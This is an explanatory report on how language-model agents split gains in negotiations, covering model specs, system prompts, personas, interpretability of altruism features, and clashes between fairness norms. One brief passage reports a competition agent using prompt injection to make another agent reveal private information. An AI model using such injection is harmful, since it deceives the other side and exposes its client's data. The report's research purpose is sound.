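Two of OpenAI's five core values could conflict when an agent negotiates for a buyer. Faithfulness to intent, which OpenAI calls the foundation, means helping people pursue what matters to them, and a buyer usually wants a low price. But the negotiation also affects the seller, and care, as Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarises it, includes attention to the circumstances of those affected and respect for relevant social and professional norms.

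None of the five values, as summarised there, is a rule for dividing a gain. Suppose a used car is worth $8,000 to its owner and $10,000 to a buyer, so a sale creates a surplus of $2,000. An honest, loyal and considerate agent could close the deal at $8,200, which gives the seller a tenth of the surplus, or at $9,000, which gives the seller half.

OpenAI has been more definite about who decides. *Our approach to the Model Spec*, from March 2026, describes benefiting humanity as the company's own goal, "not a goal we want our models to pursue autonomously". Models should instead follow a chain of command consisting of the Spec and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. This seems to leave the division largely to whoever instructs the agent, within OpenAI's limits, and it matters most when the agent has no instructions about price.

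Worked examples could settle such cases better than general values do. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new version with the old and found them similar in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that many of the added examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model how to handle difficult cases. An earlier version, from February 2025, had a rule titled "Uphold fairness" (listed in Mowshowitz, *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*). That title could refer to treating people without discrimination, which is a separate matter from how much of $100 to offer.

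The October 2026 document can't explain the offers that researchers measured earlier that year. OpenAI also acknowledges that its current models do not yet fully reflect the update, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI重构AI模型指南* (2026), a Chinese news report that draws on Reuters. A company-wide document is also unlikely to explain differences as large as the one between GPT-4o and o3-mini, which are both OpenAI models.

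#### Anthropic and the lawyers

Anthropic also trains its Claude models with a written set of principles, which it calls a constitution. In October 2026 the Financial Times reported that the company was working on the narrower question of how an agent should negotiate for a client. *AI ska förhandla din lön* (Colliander, 2026) relays the report, which relies on unnamed people with knowledge of the work. They said Anthropic had asked law firms how lawyers press a client's case while respecting the need for a reasonable outcome. Anthropic declined to comment.

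The same sources said Anthropic was considering how often an agent should check with its client, and how suspicious it should be of other agents without becoming "paranoid". One source said the company was studying "negotiation norms" for dealings between models, as 凤凰网's *未来买东西不用自己砍价* (2026) also reports. Another said it had explored having users sign a document that sets out the agent's task and the rules it must follow, much like a power of attorney. Such a document could let the user choose the norm instead of the developer, so two agents from one model family might bargain quite differently if their clients had signed different terms.

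Lawyers are a natural group to ask because their profession separates loyalty to the client from fairness to the other side. But neither duty specifies a percentage. Colliander notes that Anthropic's researchers have also looked at the rules for American stockbrokers, who must seek the best available price for a client. An agent following that rule would offer the least it thought the other side would accept, so its offers would depend on its predictions about the other side, as they did for Lu and colleagues' self-interested version.

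#### From a principle to an offer

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026) tested how much a stated attitude matters when agents trade, though it gave the attitude only as an instruction. The agents traded books on behalf of 201 employees. Half were told to be ruthless, and the other half were told to see that everyone, not just their own client, got a book they liked. Some of the second group accepted books their own clients had ranked lower so that nobody would be left without one. The ruthless agents did better for their clients by only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, while moving from Anthropic's cheapest model to a stronger one improved the result about six times as much.

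That experiment shows that agents can act on a principle of concern for others when they have just read it, but not whether the principle would have any effect if a developer used it in training and then left it out of the prompt. Lu and colleagues trained the model itself, but on numerical solutions to a game rather than a written principle. Neither experiment connects a developer's published document to the offers its models make.

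A direct test would start with one base model and two short principles, such as "get your client the best terms the other side will accept" and "seek terms that both sides would call reasonable". A researcher could generate the same number of example negotiations from each principle, fine-tune one copy of the model on each set, and measure both copies' offers with no system prompt. The examples should leave out the dictator and ultimatum games, so that any difference in those games would have to come from the principle, not from memorised answers. The researcher should also measure refusals, which changed a great deal in Lu and colleagues' experiment while the offers stayed almost the same.

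## System prompts and the described situation

A company that deploys an agent often can't retrain its model, but it can write the system prompt, and users can add their own instructions. If these instructions change offers as much as the choice of model does, some apparent differences between families could come from differences between prompts.

### Eight system prompts in the dictator game

In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) had eight models from eight developers divide $10 under eight system prompts. One prompt was empty, and three were very short, such as "You are a helpful assistant." The other four were the much longer prompts of the real chatbots DeepSeek, Claude, Gemini and xAI's Grok. Every model played under every prompt, so Gemini, for example, also played under DeepSeek's prompt.

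Trivial changes in wording also affect models' answers, so an apparent effect of the system prompt might occur with only one phrasing of the question. Einwiller and colleagues therefore wrote ten neutral versions of the question by hand and asked each one ten times, which gave up to 100 answers for each combination of model and system prompt.

A model picks its words partly at random, so ten answers to the same question show how much its answers vary by chance. The ten versions show how much its answers depend on phrasing that shouldn't matter. A real effect of a system prompt should appear in most of the versions.

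Suppose a model gives more under DeepSeek's prompt than under the empty one in nine of the ten versions. If the system prompt had no effect, and each version were equally likely to go up or down, nine or more would go up only about 1% of the time (11 chances in 1,024). If only six versions go up, the average may still rise, but one or two odd phrasings could be the cause. For this purpose, the sample size is closer to ten than to 100. Einwiller and colleagues plot all the answers for each system prompt together, so their plots don't show how many versions went up or down.

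Most of the models usually split the money equally, whatever the system prompt. The short prompts made little difference, except to Mixtral, a model from Mistral. The long ones mattered more:

- DeepSeek's prompt made DeepSeek, Gemini, GPT-4.1 mini and Llama more generous.
- Grok's prompt made Gemini, GPT-4.1 mini and Llama more generous.
- Claude's prompt had no significant effect on any model.

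A prompt that one company wrote for its own chatbot can therefore lead a rival's model to give away more money. The effect also depends on the model, since Claude 3 Haiku stayed close to an equal split throughout. The results for Llama and DeepSeek are less clear, because Einwiller and colleagues list Llama both among the models that became more generous and among those that did not change significantly. They also report that DeepSeek shifted under its own prompt, but that it barely departed from an equal split in any setting.

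When models did not give half, they mostly gave more. Grok, Gemini and Llama often gave away most of the money, and only Qwen leaned noticeably toward keeping it. People give about 28% on average in dictator games, according to a meta-analysis that Einwiller and colleagues cite.

The experiment can't show which part of a long prompt made the difference, because the four chatbot prompts differ in many ways at once. The researchers also didn't test a long, unrelated prompt, which would have shown whether length alone has an effect. A chatbot on a company's website normally runs with a prompt like these, while a researcher who calls the model directly can leave it out. The offers Gu recorded from consumer assistants may therefore partly reflect their companies' prompts.

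#### Sums and units

Einwiller and colleagues also kept the system prompt fixed and varied what was being divided, using eight amounts and eight units, including several currencies, litres of water and kilograms of rice. DeepSeek and Claude stayed near an equal split. Gemini gave away far more when the unit was "BTC" than when it was "Bitcoin", although both refer to the same currency. The measured gap between Gemini and Claude can therefore depend on whether the researcher used an abbreviation.

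Gemini also became more generous as the sum grew, whereas people become less generous. Prompts can differ in other details, such as whether the other player is a person or an AI, or how patient the agent should be, and any of these differences can lead to different results in two studies of the same model.

### One persona, different effects

Many studies give a model a persona, a short description of someone it should act as. Ma (2024), in *Can Machines Think Like Humans?*, tested whether a given persona has the same effect in different models. Nine models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Phi families, and GPT-4o, each played 10,000 dictator games.

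For each game, Ma drew a persona at random, including an age, sex, education, income and one of the 16 Myers-Briggs personality types. The situation also varied at random. The recipient could be a friend, a stranger, or a stranger whom the dictator would meet afterwards, and in some games the dictator could take money from the recipient as well as give it. Because these details varied independently, a regression could estimate the effect of each one for each model.

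Ma kept only the games in which a model had calculated the resulting payoffs correctly. This left 9,561 games for GPT-4o but only 535 for the smaller Qwen model and 773 for the smaller Phi model. The table omits those two smaller models. "More" and "less" mark a statistically reliable change in the amount given, and a dash means no reliable change.

| Model | Persona is wealthier | Persona is introverted | Persona is female | Will meet the recipient |
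|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | more | less | – | more |
| Gemma 2 9B | more | less | more | more |
| Llama 3.1 405B | – | less | more | more |
| Llama 3.1 70B | more | more | – | more |
| Llama 3.1 8B | more | less | more | more |
| Phi-3 14B | – | less | – | more |
| Qwen2.5 72B | less | – | more | more |
| GPT-4o | – | – | – | more |

A wealthier persona gave more money in four models and less in Qwen. An introverted persona gave less in two Llama models and more in the third, so responses to a persona can differ even within a family. None of the nine main traits had a reliable effect on GPT-4o, despite the large number of games. Some traits had more consistent effects across the other models. For example, personas with "feeling" or "intuitive" personality types gave more wherever those traits had a reliable effect.

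The described situation had more uniform effects than the persona. All eight models gave more when they expected to meet the recipient. Six gave more to a friend than to a stranger, and six transferred less when they could also take money. No model did the reverse in either case. The exception was the size of the sum, which raised the share that some models gave and lowered it for others.

This may be because people write about meeting someone again in fairly consistent ways, while stories about rich people include both philanthropists and misers. Ma did not test this explanation. The table shows only the direction of each effect, not its size, and with thousands of games even a very small effect can be reliable.

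These reversals make it harder to use personas as a measuring instrument. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) proposes testing theories of negotiation by setting an agent's warmth and dominance in small steps and holding them steady, which is impossible with human negotiators. This should work well within one model, but the same description may produce different amounts of warmth in different models, so a researcher would have to check the scale separately for each one.

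### How one word acts inside a model

*Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models* examines how an instruction takes effect inside a model. The researchers had the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 assistant play the dictator game with $100. Their two system prompts, "You are a generous decision maker" and "You are a selfish decision maker", differed by one word.

Llama gave away 46.4% on average when the prompt contained neither "generous" nor "selfish". Calling it a generous decision maker raised this by less than 3 percentage points, to 49.1%, while calling it a selfish one lowered it by about 24 points, to 22.1%.

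#### Finding the features

A language model processes text in layers (32 in this case). After each layer, the model's internal activity is a long list of numbers that mixes many signals. A sparse autoencoder is a separate program that researchers train to rewrite this list as a combination of a few features from a very large set. Each feature has a direction (a fixed pattern across the list) and a level of activity, and many features correspond to a recognisable topic or idea.

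The researchers recorded Llama's activity at the end of each prompt and subtracted one record from the other. They then scored every feature by how closely its direction matched the difference:

score = (activity under "generous" − activity under "selfish") · direction of the feature

The dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding up the results. A large positive score means that the word "generous" pushes the model's activity in that feature's direction, and a large negative score means that "selfish" does.

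Because a feature could score highly through some accident of wording, the researchers repeated the comparison with eight other pairs of prompts, which changed the sum of money, the phrasing of the task, or the adjectives (such as "prosocial" and "egoistic"). They kept only features that ranked highly in all nine pairs and always pointed the same way. From these they selected the 2,048 with the highest average scores, about one in every 4,000 features in the model. Most were in the middle layers.

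The researchers interpreted the features by checking which words each one makes more likely. For some, these are words such as "zero" and "minimal", and for others, "split" and "equal". Among the features that matched a list of words about dividing things, about two thirds were in the self-interested group and one third in the fairness group. This sorting is rough, because a feature counted as self-interested if just one of the ten words it raises most was on the list, which includes words as common as "all" and "low".

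The researchers also compared how active the features were on two kinds of unrelated task: problems that need several steps of reasoning, and quicker judgments, such as whether a film review is positive. Of the 2,048 features, 328 were relatively more active on the reasoning problems and 327 on the quicker judgments. The rest were active too rarely on these tasks, or too evenly across them, to classify.

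#### Changing the features

A feature can accompany generous answers without causing them. To test for causation, the researchers left Llama's "generous" prompt unchanged but replaced the activity of chosen features with the levels recorded under the "selfish" prompt.

| Features replaced | Fall in the share given |
|---|---|
| 328 features linked to reasoning problems | 10.3 points |
| 327 features linked to quick judgments | 1.0 point |
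| Equally large random set of the unclassified features | 0.6 points |

The reverse replacement raised giving under the "selfish" prompt. The features linked to reasoning problems therefore help cause the change in giving. They don't explain all of it, since replacing them closed less than 40% of the 27-point gap between the two prompts.

The same group contains features that favour "zero" and features that favour "equal", and in this game the model answered with a single number, without writing any steps, so the result doesn't show that reasoning makes Llama generous. Li and Shirado compared models with and without written reasoning and found that those with reasoning gave less.

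The researchers then strengthened or weakened the features with no persona in the prompt at all. Suppose that a feature's activity is 6 under "generous" and 2 under "selfish" (invented numbers). The difference is 4, so the researchers can push the model toward generosity by adding 4 units in that feature's direction, or toward selfishness by subtracting 4. They combined these steps for all the classified features, leaving out the first and last layers:

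new activity = old activity + α × (sum of the steps)

A positive α moved Llama's gifts toward an equal split, and a negative α moved them toward nothing. Larger values had larger effects.

#### Other games

The researchers then applied the same push in games they had not used to choose the features. In the trust game, Llama normally invested 16.4% of its money, compared with 43.2% when α was 1 and 2.8% when α was −1. The push also changed contributions to a public fund, ultimatum offers, and gifts in dictator games where the recipient got a quarter of each dollar or four times as much. The direction was the same in every game. Lu and colleagues got less consistent results when they fine-tuned GPT-4o on one game and tested it on others, though they used a different model and method.

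With a positive α, Llama's minimum acceptable offer as a responder in the ultimatum game rose. A more generous responder would accept less and let the other player keep more, whereas a player more attached to equal shares would both offer more and demand more. Araujo and Uhlig saw the same pattern across models, as most of those that offered more also had higher minimums. The word "generous" may therefore strengthen something in Llama that is closer to a norm of equal division than to generosity.

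One check counts against the simpler explanation that the push just makes larger numbers more likely. When the researchers applied the push to three short puzzles with numerical answers, such as the price of a ball that costs $10 less than a bat, the answers barely changed. However, an answer that a model can calculate may be harder to shift than a free choice.

These results come from one small model, so they can't show why families differ, but they do suggest a way to find out. Two families might contain similar features but differ in how active those features are when the prompt has no persona. If so, changing that activity by the right amount in one family should make its offers resemble the other's. Researchers have already published sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2, so comparing Gemma with Llama is feasible.

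### Whether the model or the instruction matters more

Negotiation experiments seem to conflict on how much instructions matter. In some, the choice of model matters more than the instructions, while in others, a single model behaves very differently depending on its instructions.

#### Evidence for the model

In *Project Swap*, its book-trading experiment, Anthropic re-ran each market dozens of times with different models and instructions. Using a stronger model helped clients about six times as much as telling agents to be ruthless instead of considerate.

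Part of the reason may be that the agents knew too little about their clients' tastes for tough bargaining to help. An agent gains little from bargaining ruthlessly for a book its client doesn't want. Each agent had learned its client's taste from a chat of about five minutes. When an agent ranked ten books for its client, it put 61% of the pairs in the same order as the client did, while guessing would get 50% right. Anthropic attributes most of the market's shortcomings to this missing information.

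Anthropic's *Project Deal*, an earlier experiment in which agents bought and sold employees' belongings for real money, had a similar result. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals*, sellers with Claude Opus, the stronger of two models, received $2.68 more per item on average, and buyers with Opus paid $2.45 less. The median price was $12. Participants' instructions about how to negotiate barely mattered.

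Participants wrote those instructions as they liked, so the set was not controlled. Some told their agents to start with very low offers. One asked for the style of "an exasperated cowboy down on his luck", which changes how an agent talks but doesn't specify what price to accept. If many instructions were like this one, a small average effect is unsurprising.

Both experiments also measured how well agents did for their clients, which depends on skill as well as norms. A stronger model may get a better price because it keeps track of more offers, even if it applies the same standard of fairness as a weaker one. Since all the agents were Claude models, neither experiment compares model families.

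#### Evidence for the instruction

In *Agentic Interactions* (2025), Imas, Lee and Misra studied a market in which people wrote the instructions for agents that bought and sold on their behalf. Results varied at least as much as when people negotiated in person. Each agent faced a range of opponents, which let the researchers separate the influence of the person who wrote its instructions from that of its opponent. They conclude that who designs an agent matters as much as shared information or code, and often more.

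Imas and colleagues call the skill of instructing an agent to pursue one's own goals "machine fluency", and they found that it varied with the kind of person who wrote the instructions (abstract reprinted in Marginal Revolution, *Agentic interactions*, 2025). According to a company blog, Ellmo (2026), every agent in the study ran on the same model. The blog reports that the author of the prompt accounted for about 73% of the variation in who got the better deal, and that results between agents were 16.5% more dispersed than results between people.

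Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) likewise used a single model, GPT-4o-mini, in the competition they ran for *Advancing AI Negotiations*. Its 253 participants, from more than 50 countries, wrote prompts for negotiating agents and could revise them after practice rounds. In the final round, every agent negotiated with every other over the price of a chair, a lease and a job offer. The paper reports about 120,000 negotiations, and 凤凰网 gives a later total of more than 180,000.

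Vaccaro and colleagues used another model to score each prompt from 0 to 100 for warmth, meaning friendliness and attention to the other side's needs, and also compared agents by dominance. Agents with warm prompts reached agreement more often. In the deals they reached, warm agents took a smaller share of the gains and dominant agents took a larger one. In the lease and job negotiations, where both sides could gain by trading concessions on different issues, warm agents still earned more overall because they failed to reach a deal less often.

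So a prompt affects both how an agent divides a surplus and whether there is one to divide. But the competition can't show that warmth itself was responsible, because participants chose how warm to make their prompts, and those who wrote warm prompts may also have prepared their agents better in other ways. *Personality engineering with AI agents* recommends assigning different levels of warmth to otherwise identical prompts, which would remove this problem.

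Some participants also found tactics outside ordinary bargaining. In one negotiation, an agent used prompt injection (hiding instructions in a message) to get the other agent to reveal private information. A person's share may depend on how well their agent resists such tricks, whatever norm it follows.

#### Why the answer depends on what researchers compare

These findings don't contradict each other. Imas and colleagues and Vaccaro and colleagues used one model each, so none of the variation in their results could come from differences between models. The 73% is a share of the variation among agents that all run on the same model. *Project Swap* compared Anthropic's cheapest model with a stronger one, but its comparison of attitudes used only two instructions. Hundreds of people writing their own prompts will produce a much wider range of instructions, including some bad ones.

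The effect of the range is easy to calculate in the simplest case. Suppose that two models differ by m points under every prompt, and two prompts differ by p points in both models. If a researcher tests all four combinations equally often, the model's share of the variation between them is

m² / (m² + p²).

Suppose a second model always gives 10 points less than Llama did in the altruism experiment. With the neutral and "generous" prompts, p is 2.7 and the choice of model accounts for 93% of the variation. Replacing the neutral prompt with the "selfish" one raises p to 27 and lowers the model's share to 12%, even though the two models are the same.

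The choice of models matters just as much. In Li and Shirado's dictator game, four models without reasoning were within 9 points of one another. In Araujo and Uhlig's ultimatum game, GPT-5 mini and the small Llama model were 60 points apart. Prompts would probably seem more important to a researcher who compared two of the first four models than to one who compared the second pair.

#### When one prompt moves two models differently

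The formula assumes that a prompt has the same effect in every model, but the experiments with system prompts and personas show that this is often false. The following table uses invented numbers for two models, A and B, that propose how to split $100.

| | Prompt: "Be fair to both sides" | Prompt: "Get the best price you can" | Effect of changing the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A offers | $50 | $40 | $10 |
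| Model B offers | $45 | $5 | $40 |
| Effect of changing the model | $5 | $35 | |

Model A with the first prompt offers $50, which is $45 more than model B offers with the second. The share of this gap attributed to the model depends on whether the model or the prompt is changed first. Changing the model first lowers the offer from $50 to $45, and then changing the prompt lowers it to $5, so the model accounts for $5 of the $45 gap, or 11%. Changing the prompt first lowers the offer from $50 to $40, and then changing the model lowers it to $5, so the model accounts for $35, or 78%.

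Neither order is more correct. Most of the gap exists because model B responds strongly to the second prompt, and that response requires both the model and the prompt.

Statisticians can avoid choosing an order by comparing averages. Model A offers $45 on average and model B $25, while the first prompt yields $47.50 on average and the second $22.50. By this method, the model accounts for 32% of the variation among the four offers and the prompt for 50%. The remaining 18% is an interaction, which comes from the particular combination of model and prompt. These percentages also depend on the range of prompts tested, and all three would change if a third prompt were added that both models answered in the same way.

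The individual offers are more useful than any of these percentages because people can use them to make practical decisions. For a company that already uses model B, rewriting the prompt could change its offers by $40. For a company that insists on a particular prompt, switching models would change its offers by $35 with the second prompt but only $5 with the first.

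## Why agents with different norms can fail to agree

Someone who deploys an agent chooses its model and prompt, but the other side chooses those for its own agent. Whether the two agents can make a deal depends on how compatible their norms are, and two reasonable norms may not be compatible.

### Several good deals and no agreed way to choose

A deal is efficient, or Pareto-optimal, if no other deal would make one party better off without making the other worse off. A bargaining problem is a situation with several efficient outcomes that the parties rank differently. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) also requires each of these outcomes to be an equilibrium, meaning that neither party can gain by changing only its own strategy.

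*Methods, Models, and the Evolution of Moral Psychology* (2019) describes a small version of the Nash bargaining game. Two players divide 10 units, and each demands 3, 5 or 7. If the demands add up to 10 or less, each player gets what they asked for. Otherwise both get nothing.

| | Second demands 3 | Second demands 5 | Second demands 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First demands 3 | 3, 3 | 3, 5 | 3, 7 |
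| First demands 5 | 5, 3 | 5, 5 | 0, 0 |
| First demands 7 | 7, 3 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

Three outcomes use up all 10 units: 3 and 7, 5 and 5, and 7 and 3. All three are equilibria. A player who gets only 3, for instance, would get nothing by asking for more. The players therefore need a way to choose among them, and a shared norm such as "demand half" provides one. If they follow different norms, their demands can add up to more than 10.

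Suppose two firms earn $1,000 from a joint project, and firm A did 70% of the work. Each firm sends an agent to divide the money. Each agent follows a norm of either equal shares or shares proportional to the work each firm did, and it demands exactly what its firm would get under that norm.

| A's agent believes in | B's agent believes in | A demands | B demands | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equality | Equality | $500 | $500 | $1,000 |
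| Contribution | Contribution | $700 | $300 | $1,000 |
| Contribution | Equality | $700 | $500 | $1,200 |
| Equality | Contribution | $500 | $300 | $800 |

In the third row, the agents together claim $200 more than is available, although each asks only for what it considers fair. In the fourth row, the two sides swap norms and $200 goes unclaimed, so whether the norms clash depends on which side holds which.

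Among people, the third row is probably more common than the fourth, because people tend to prefer the norm that benefits them. *Creating Convergence* (Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff, 1997) describes an earlier experiment on fair pay. One person had worked 7 hours for $25, and participants said how much another person should get for working 10 hours. Participants cast as the 10-hour worker named $35.24 on average, almost exactly the same hourly rate. Those cast as the 7-hour worker named $30.29, about halfway between equal hourly pay and equal total pay.

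Agents with incompatible demands fail to reach a deal only if neither will settle for less. Torges, in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, asks why an agent would refuse a low offer when refusing could do it great harm, as when two powers divide territory and the alternative is war. One answer is that an agent known to refuse unfair offers is harder to exploit. An AI system could acquire a commitment to refuse such offers by imitating people, or through training in which agents that refused them did better. Its developer could also build the commitment in.

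Torges expects systems to fail to agree more often when developers train them separately, because a system learns to deal with partners like those it meets in training. The agents could try to agree on a norm first, but each norm favours one side, so choosing between them is another bargaining problem.

### Crossing the offers and minimums of six models

Araujo and Uhlig did not have their six models bargain with each other, but comparing each model's average offer with every model's average minimum acceptable offer gives a rough check of whether they would agree. In the grid, "deal" means the offer is at least as high as the minimum.

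| Proposer and average offer | GPT-5 mini accepts 0.2% | Large Llama accepts 10.0% | Gemma accepts 11.8% | DeepSeek accepts 16.5% | Small Llama accepts 36.3% | Mistral accepts 46.7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini, 7.5% | deal | none | none | none | none | none |
| Gemma, 23.2% | deal | deal | deal | deal | none | none |
| DeepSeek, 33.1% | deal | deal | deal | deal | none | none |
| Large Llama, 44.1% | deal | deal | deal | deal | deal | none |
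| Mistral, 62.3% | deal | deal | deal | deal | deal | deal |
| Small Llama, 67.9% | deal | deal | deal | deal | deal | deal |

None of the six pairings fails when a model deals with a copy of itself (self-play), but 10 of the 30 pairings fail when it deals with a different model (cross-play). GPT-5 mini is the proposer in five of those 10. These results are calculated from averages, not measured in an experiment, and the calculation assumes that no model adapts to its opponent.

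GPT-5 mini's offers fail because it mispredicts what its partner will accept, whereas the two firms' agents failed to agree because they disagreed about what was fair. In one rationale that Araujo and Uhlig quote, GPT-5 mini wrote that a rational responder should accept any positive amount. GPT-5 mini itself accepts nearly any positive amount, but the other five models all require more on average. Better predictions could fix its offers without changing its norm.

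The table uses the grid to calculate what each model would earn per game on average, as a share of the sum, if it played each of the other five once as proposer and once as responder.

| Model | As proposer | As responder | Both roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 46% | 41% | 44% |
| Large Llama | 45% | 37% | 41% |
| DeepSeek | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Small Llama | 32% | 21% | 27% |
| Mistral | 38% | 14% | 26% |
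| GPT-5 mini | 0% | 46% | 23% |

GPT-5 mini, the model closest to the textbook solution, would earn the least. Mistral and the small Llama model would do almost as badly, because they give away most of the money as proposers and turn down many offers as responders. Every model would average 50% across the two roles when playing against its own copies, so a developer who tested only in self-play would see none of these differences.

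Three of the ten offers miss the minimum by less than 4 percentage points, and Mistral's answers in particular vary a good deal, so real pairings would sometimes succeed where the grid has "none".

The number of failures also depends on the version of the game. According to Araujo and Uhlig's regression estimates, only 4 of the 30 mixed pairings would fail if two AIs divided $10, all with GPT-5 mini proposing. With larger sums, a model may offer less than it would accept itself. Gemma's estimated offer to another AI falls from 50% at $10 to 5% at $10,000, while the minimum it would accept stays between 16% and 19%.

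A model's role can have the same effect. The DeepSeek model advises a person to offer an AI 10%, but when it is the AI receiving the offer, it requires between 13% and 27%, depending on the sum. Araujo and Uhlig calculate that a person who followed the model's advice against a copy of it would earn nothing.

A single minimum can also mislead because it implies that the responder accepts every higher offer. In *Sharing norms and negotiations across cultures*, Lange, Miniesy and colleagues (2023) asked 592 participants at universities in Egypt and Germany whether they would accept each possible offer. Equal splits were the most popular with everyone, but Egyptian participants became less willing to accept as offers rose above half. When the proposer offered everything, only 61% of Egyptian men and 66% of Egyptian women accepted. A model with the same attitude might refuse the offers of Mistral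 and the small Llama model, even though those offers succeed everywhere in the grid.

### Learning agents with different norms

Stastny and colleagues tested the problem with agents that learn by trial and error. These were small programs rather than language models, and they played four repeated games:

| Game | Rules | Efficient ways to cooperate |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Each player earns more by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate | One obvious way |
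| Coin Game | Any coin earns 1 point, but taking the other player's coin costs that player 2 | One obvious way |
| Bach or Stravinsky | Two concerts are worth 4 and 1, or 2 and 2, to the players if they go together, and nothing if they go separately | Several |
| Bargaining Coin Game | Players can take some coins only together and others only alone | Several |

In the concert game, going to Bach gives the first player 4 and the second 1, while going to Stravinsky gives each of them 2. Someone who wants the largest total chooses Bach (5 against 4), and someone who puts the worse-off player first chooses Stravinsky (2 against 1). Someone who wants the largest product of the two payoffs tosses a coin, which gives the players 3 and 1.5 on average and a product of 4.5, compared with 4 for either concert. All three principles are impartial, because swapping the players' names would not change the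 choice.

If one concert had been worth 3 to the first player and 2 to the second, and the other concert the reverse, a fair coin toss would have satisfied all three principles. Stastny and colleagues therefore focus on games in which the players' positions differ. A plain $100 split is closer to symmetric, so it leaves less room for disagreement over principles.

#### What happened when separately trained agents met

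The researchers used two kinds of learning agent. The first anticipates how its behaviour will change what the other player learns. The second learns to cooperate according to a norm the researchers choose, and punishes a partner that departs from it. After training, the researchers paired some agents with their training partners and others with agents that had trained separately.

In the prisoner's dilemma and the ordinary Coin Game, separately trained agents usually cooperated. In the other two games, they did slightly worse than agents trained together if they shared a norm, and much worse if their norms differed. The first kind of agent had no explicit norm, but in the concert game different training runs settled on different concerts, so agents from different runs often failed to meet.

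The most detailed results come from the Bargaining Coin Game. The players' combined payoff is highest when they always take the shared coins together, but one player gains more from those coins. Under a norm that penalises inequality, the other player may take some coins alone to catch up. Scores run from 0, when cooperation fails, to 1, the best possible result under one of the norms.

| First agent's norm | Second agent wants the highest total | Second agent wants less inequality | Second agent can follow either |
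|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Less inequality | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Can follow either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

When the two agents had different norms, they scored either 0.12 or 0.92, depending on which agent had which norm. The example of the two firms suggests why. If the favoured agent cares only about the total, it may punish its partner for catching up, as if that were cheating. Stastny and colleagues observed agents punishing behaviour that merely followed another impartial norm. With the norms reversed, the favoured agent would let its partner take extra coins, but the partner doesn't try to, so neither has a reason to punish the other.

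#### The cost of being adaptable

The adaptable agents, shown in the last row and column of the table, can follow either norm. When an adaptable agent detects that its partner is following the other norm, it picks again at random from the two. It punishes only behaviour that fits neither. Putting an adaptable agent in the worst pairing raised the score from 0.12 to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which agent it replaced.

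An adaptable agent is also easy to exploit, because it ends up following the norm of any partner that refuses to change. The concert game shows why this tempts developers to build stubborn agents. Suppose two adaptable players are equally likely to settle on either concert and lose no time in settling.

| | Second player adapts | Second player insists on Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| First player adapts | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
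| First player insists on Bach | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

An agent that insists earns more against a partner that adapts (4 instead of 3 as the first player, and 2 instead of 1.5 as the second). Each developer would therefore like its own agent to insist, but if both agents insist, they both earn nothing.

Stastny and colleagues argue that better learning can't fully remove this tradeoff. Suppose the first agent's strategy comes from an equilibrium in which both go to Bach, and the second agent's from one in which both go to Stravinsky. When they meet, the first can earn at most 2 per round. If it earned more, its counterpart in the Stravinsky equilibrium could gain by switching to the first agent's strategy, so Stravinsky wouldn't be an equilibrium. By the same reasoning, the second agent can earn at most 1. Together they can earn at most 3, which is less than the total from either concert. Agents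 can exceed this limit only with strategies that don't form an equilibrium, which gives a partner some way to exploit them.

In the experiments, each agent knew exactly what every outcome was worth to the other, an advantage real negotiators lack. The researchers also gave adaptable agents a list of norms to choose from. Language models can explain their reasons to each other and have learned from much of the same text, which might help them find a common norm.

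### No deal, a one-sided deal or a common norm

Negotiators with different norms may fail to reach a deal, reach one that favours the tougher side, or come to share a norm. Experiments with people offer some evidence on each outcome.

#### No deal

Babcock and colleagues had 49 pairs of business students negotiate a lawsuit over a traffic accident. The plaintiff wanted $100,000, and both sides read the same 27 pages of evidence. Each had to pay $5,000 in legal fees for every five minutes without a settlement. If they hadn't settled after half an hour, the plaintiff received what a real judge had awarded after reading the same material.

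Before negotiating, the students guessed the award, and plaintiffs usually guessed higher than defendants. The average gap was $6,562 in pairs that settled and $41,800 in pairs that did not. *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict* (Thompson and Loewenstein, 1992) likewise reports that strikes, which cost both sides money, tended to last longer when negotiators had more biased views of what was fair. People from the same culture can disagree about fairness just because they are on opposite sides, and copies of one model might disagree for the same reason if each represents a different client.

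The evidence that different national norms prevent deals is weaker. In *An Economic Anatomy of Culture*, Chuah, Hoffmann and colleagues (2005) had 366 Malaysian Chinese and British participants play the ultimatum game, some with compatriots and others with people from the other country. Malaysian proposers offered more, but the two nationalities refused offers at similar rates. Most proposers in both groups offered exactly half, which left little to disagree about. Comparing refusal rates by nationality also cannot show whether mixed pairs failed to agree more often than pairs from the same country.

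Torges cites a review in which most studies found less cooperation between cultures than within them. He considers this weak evidence about norms because people may distrust strangers. Mistaken expectations could also reduce cooperation between cultures. In Lange and colleagues' dictator game, Egyptian men expected German men to give them 41 of 100 tokens but received about 25. German men expected 24 from Egyptian men and received 43.

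When people deal with each other repeatedly, a clash of norms can start a feud as well as ruin a deal. *Normative conflict and feuds* (Nikiforakis, Noussair and Wilkening, 2012) describes a public goods game in which some players benefited more from the common fund than others. Players could reasonably disagree about whether everyone should contribute the same amount or those who gained more should contribute more. Under these conditions, a punished player was much more likely to punish back and start a feud. Punishment that would normally enforce a norm looked like an attack to someone who held a different one.

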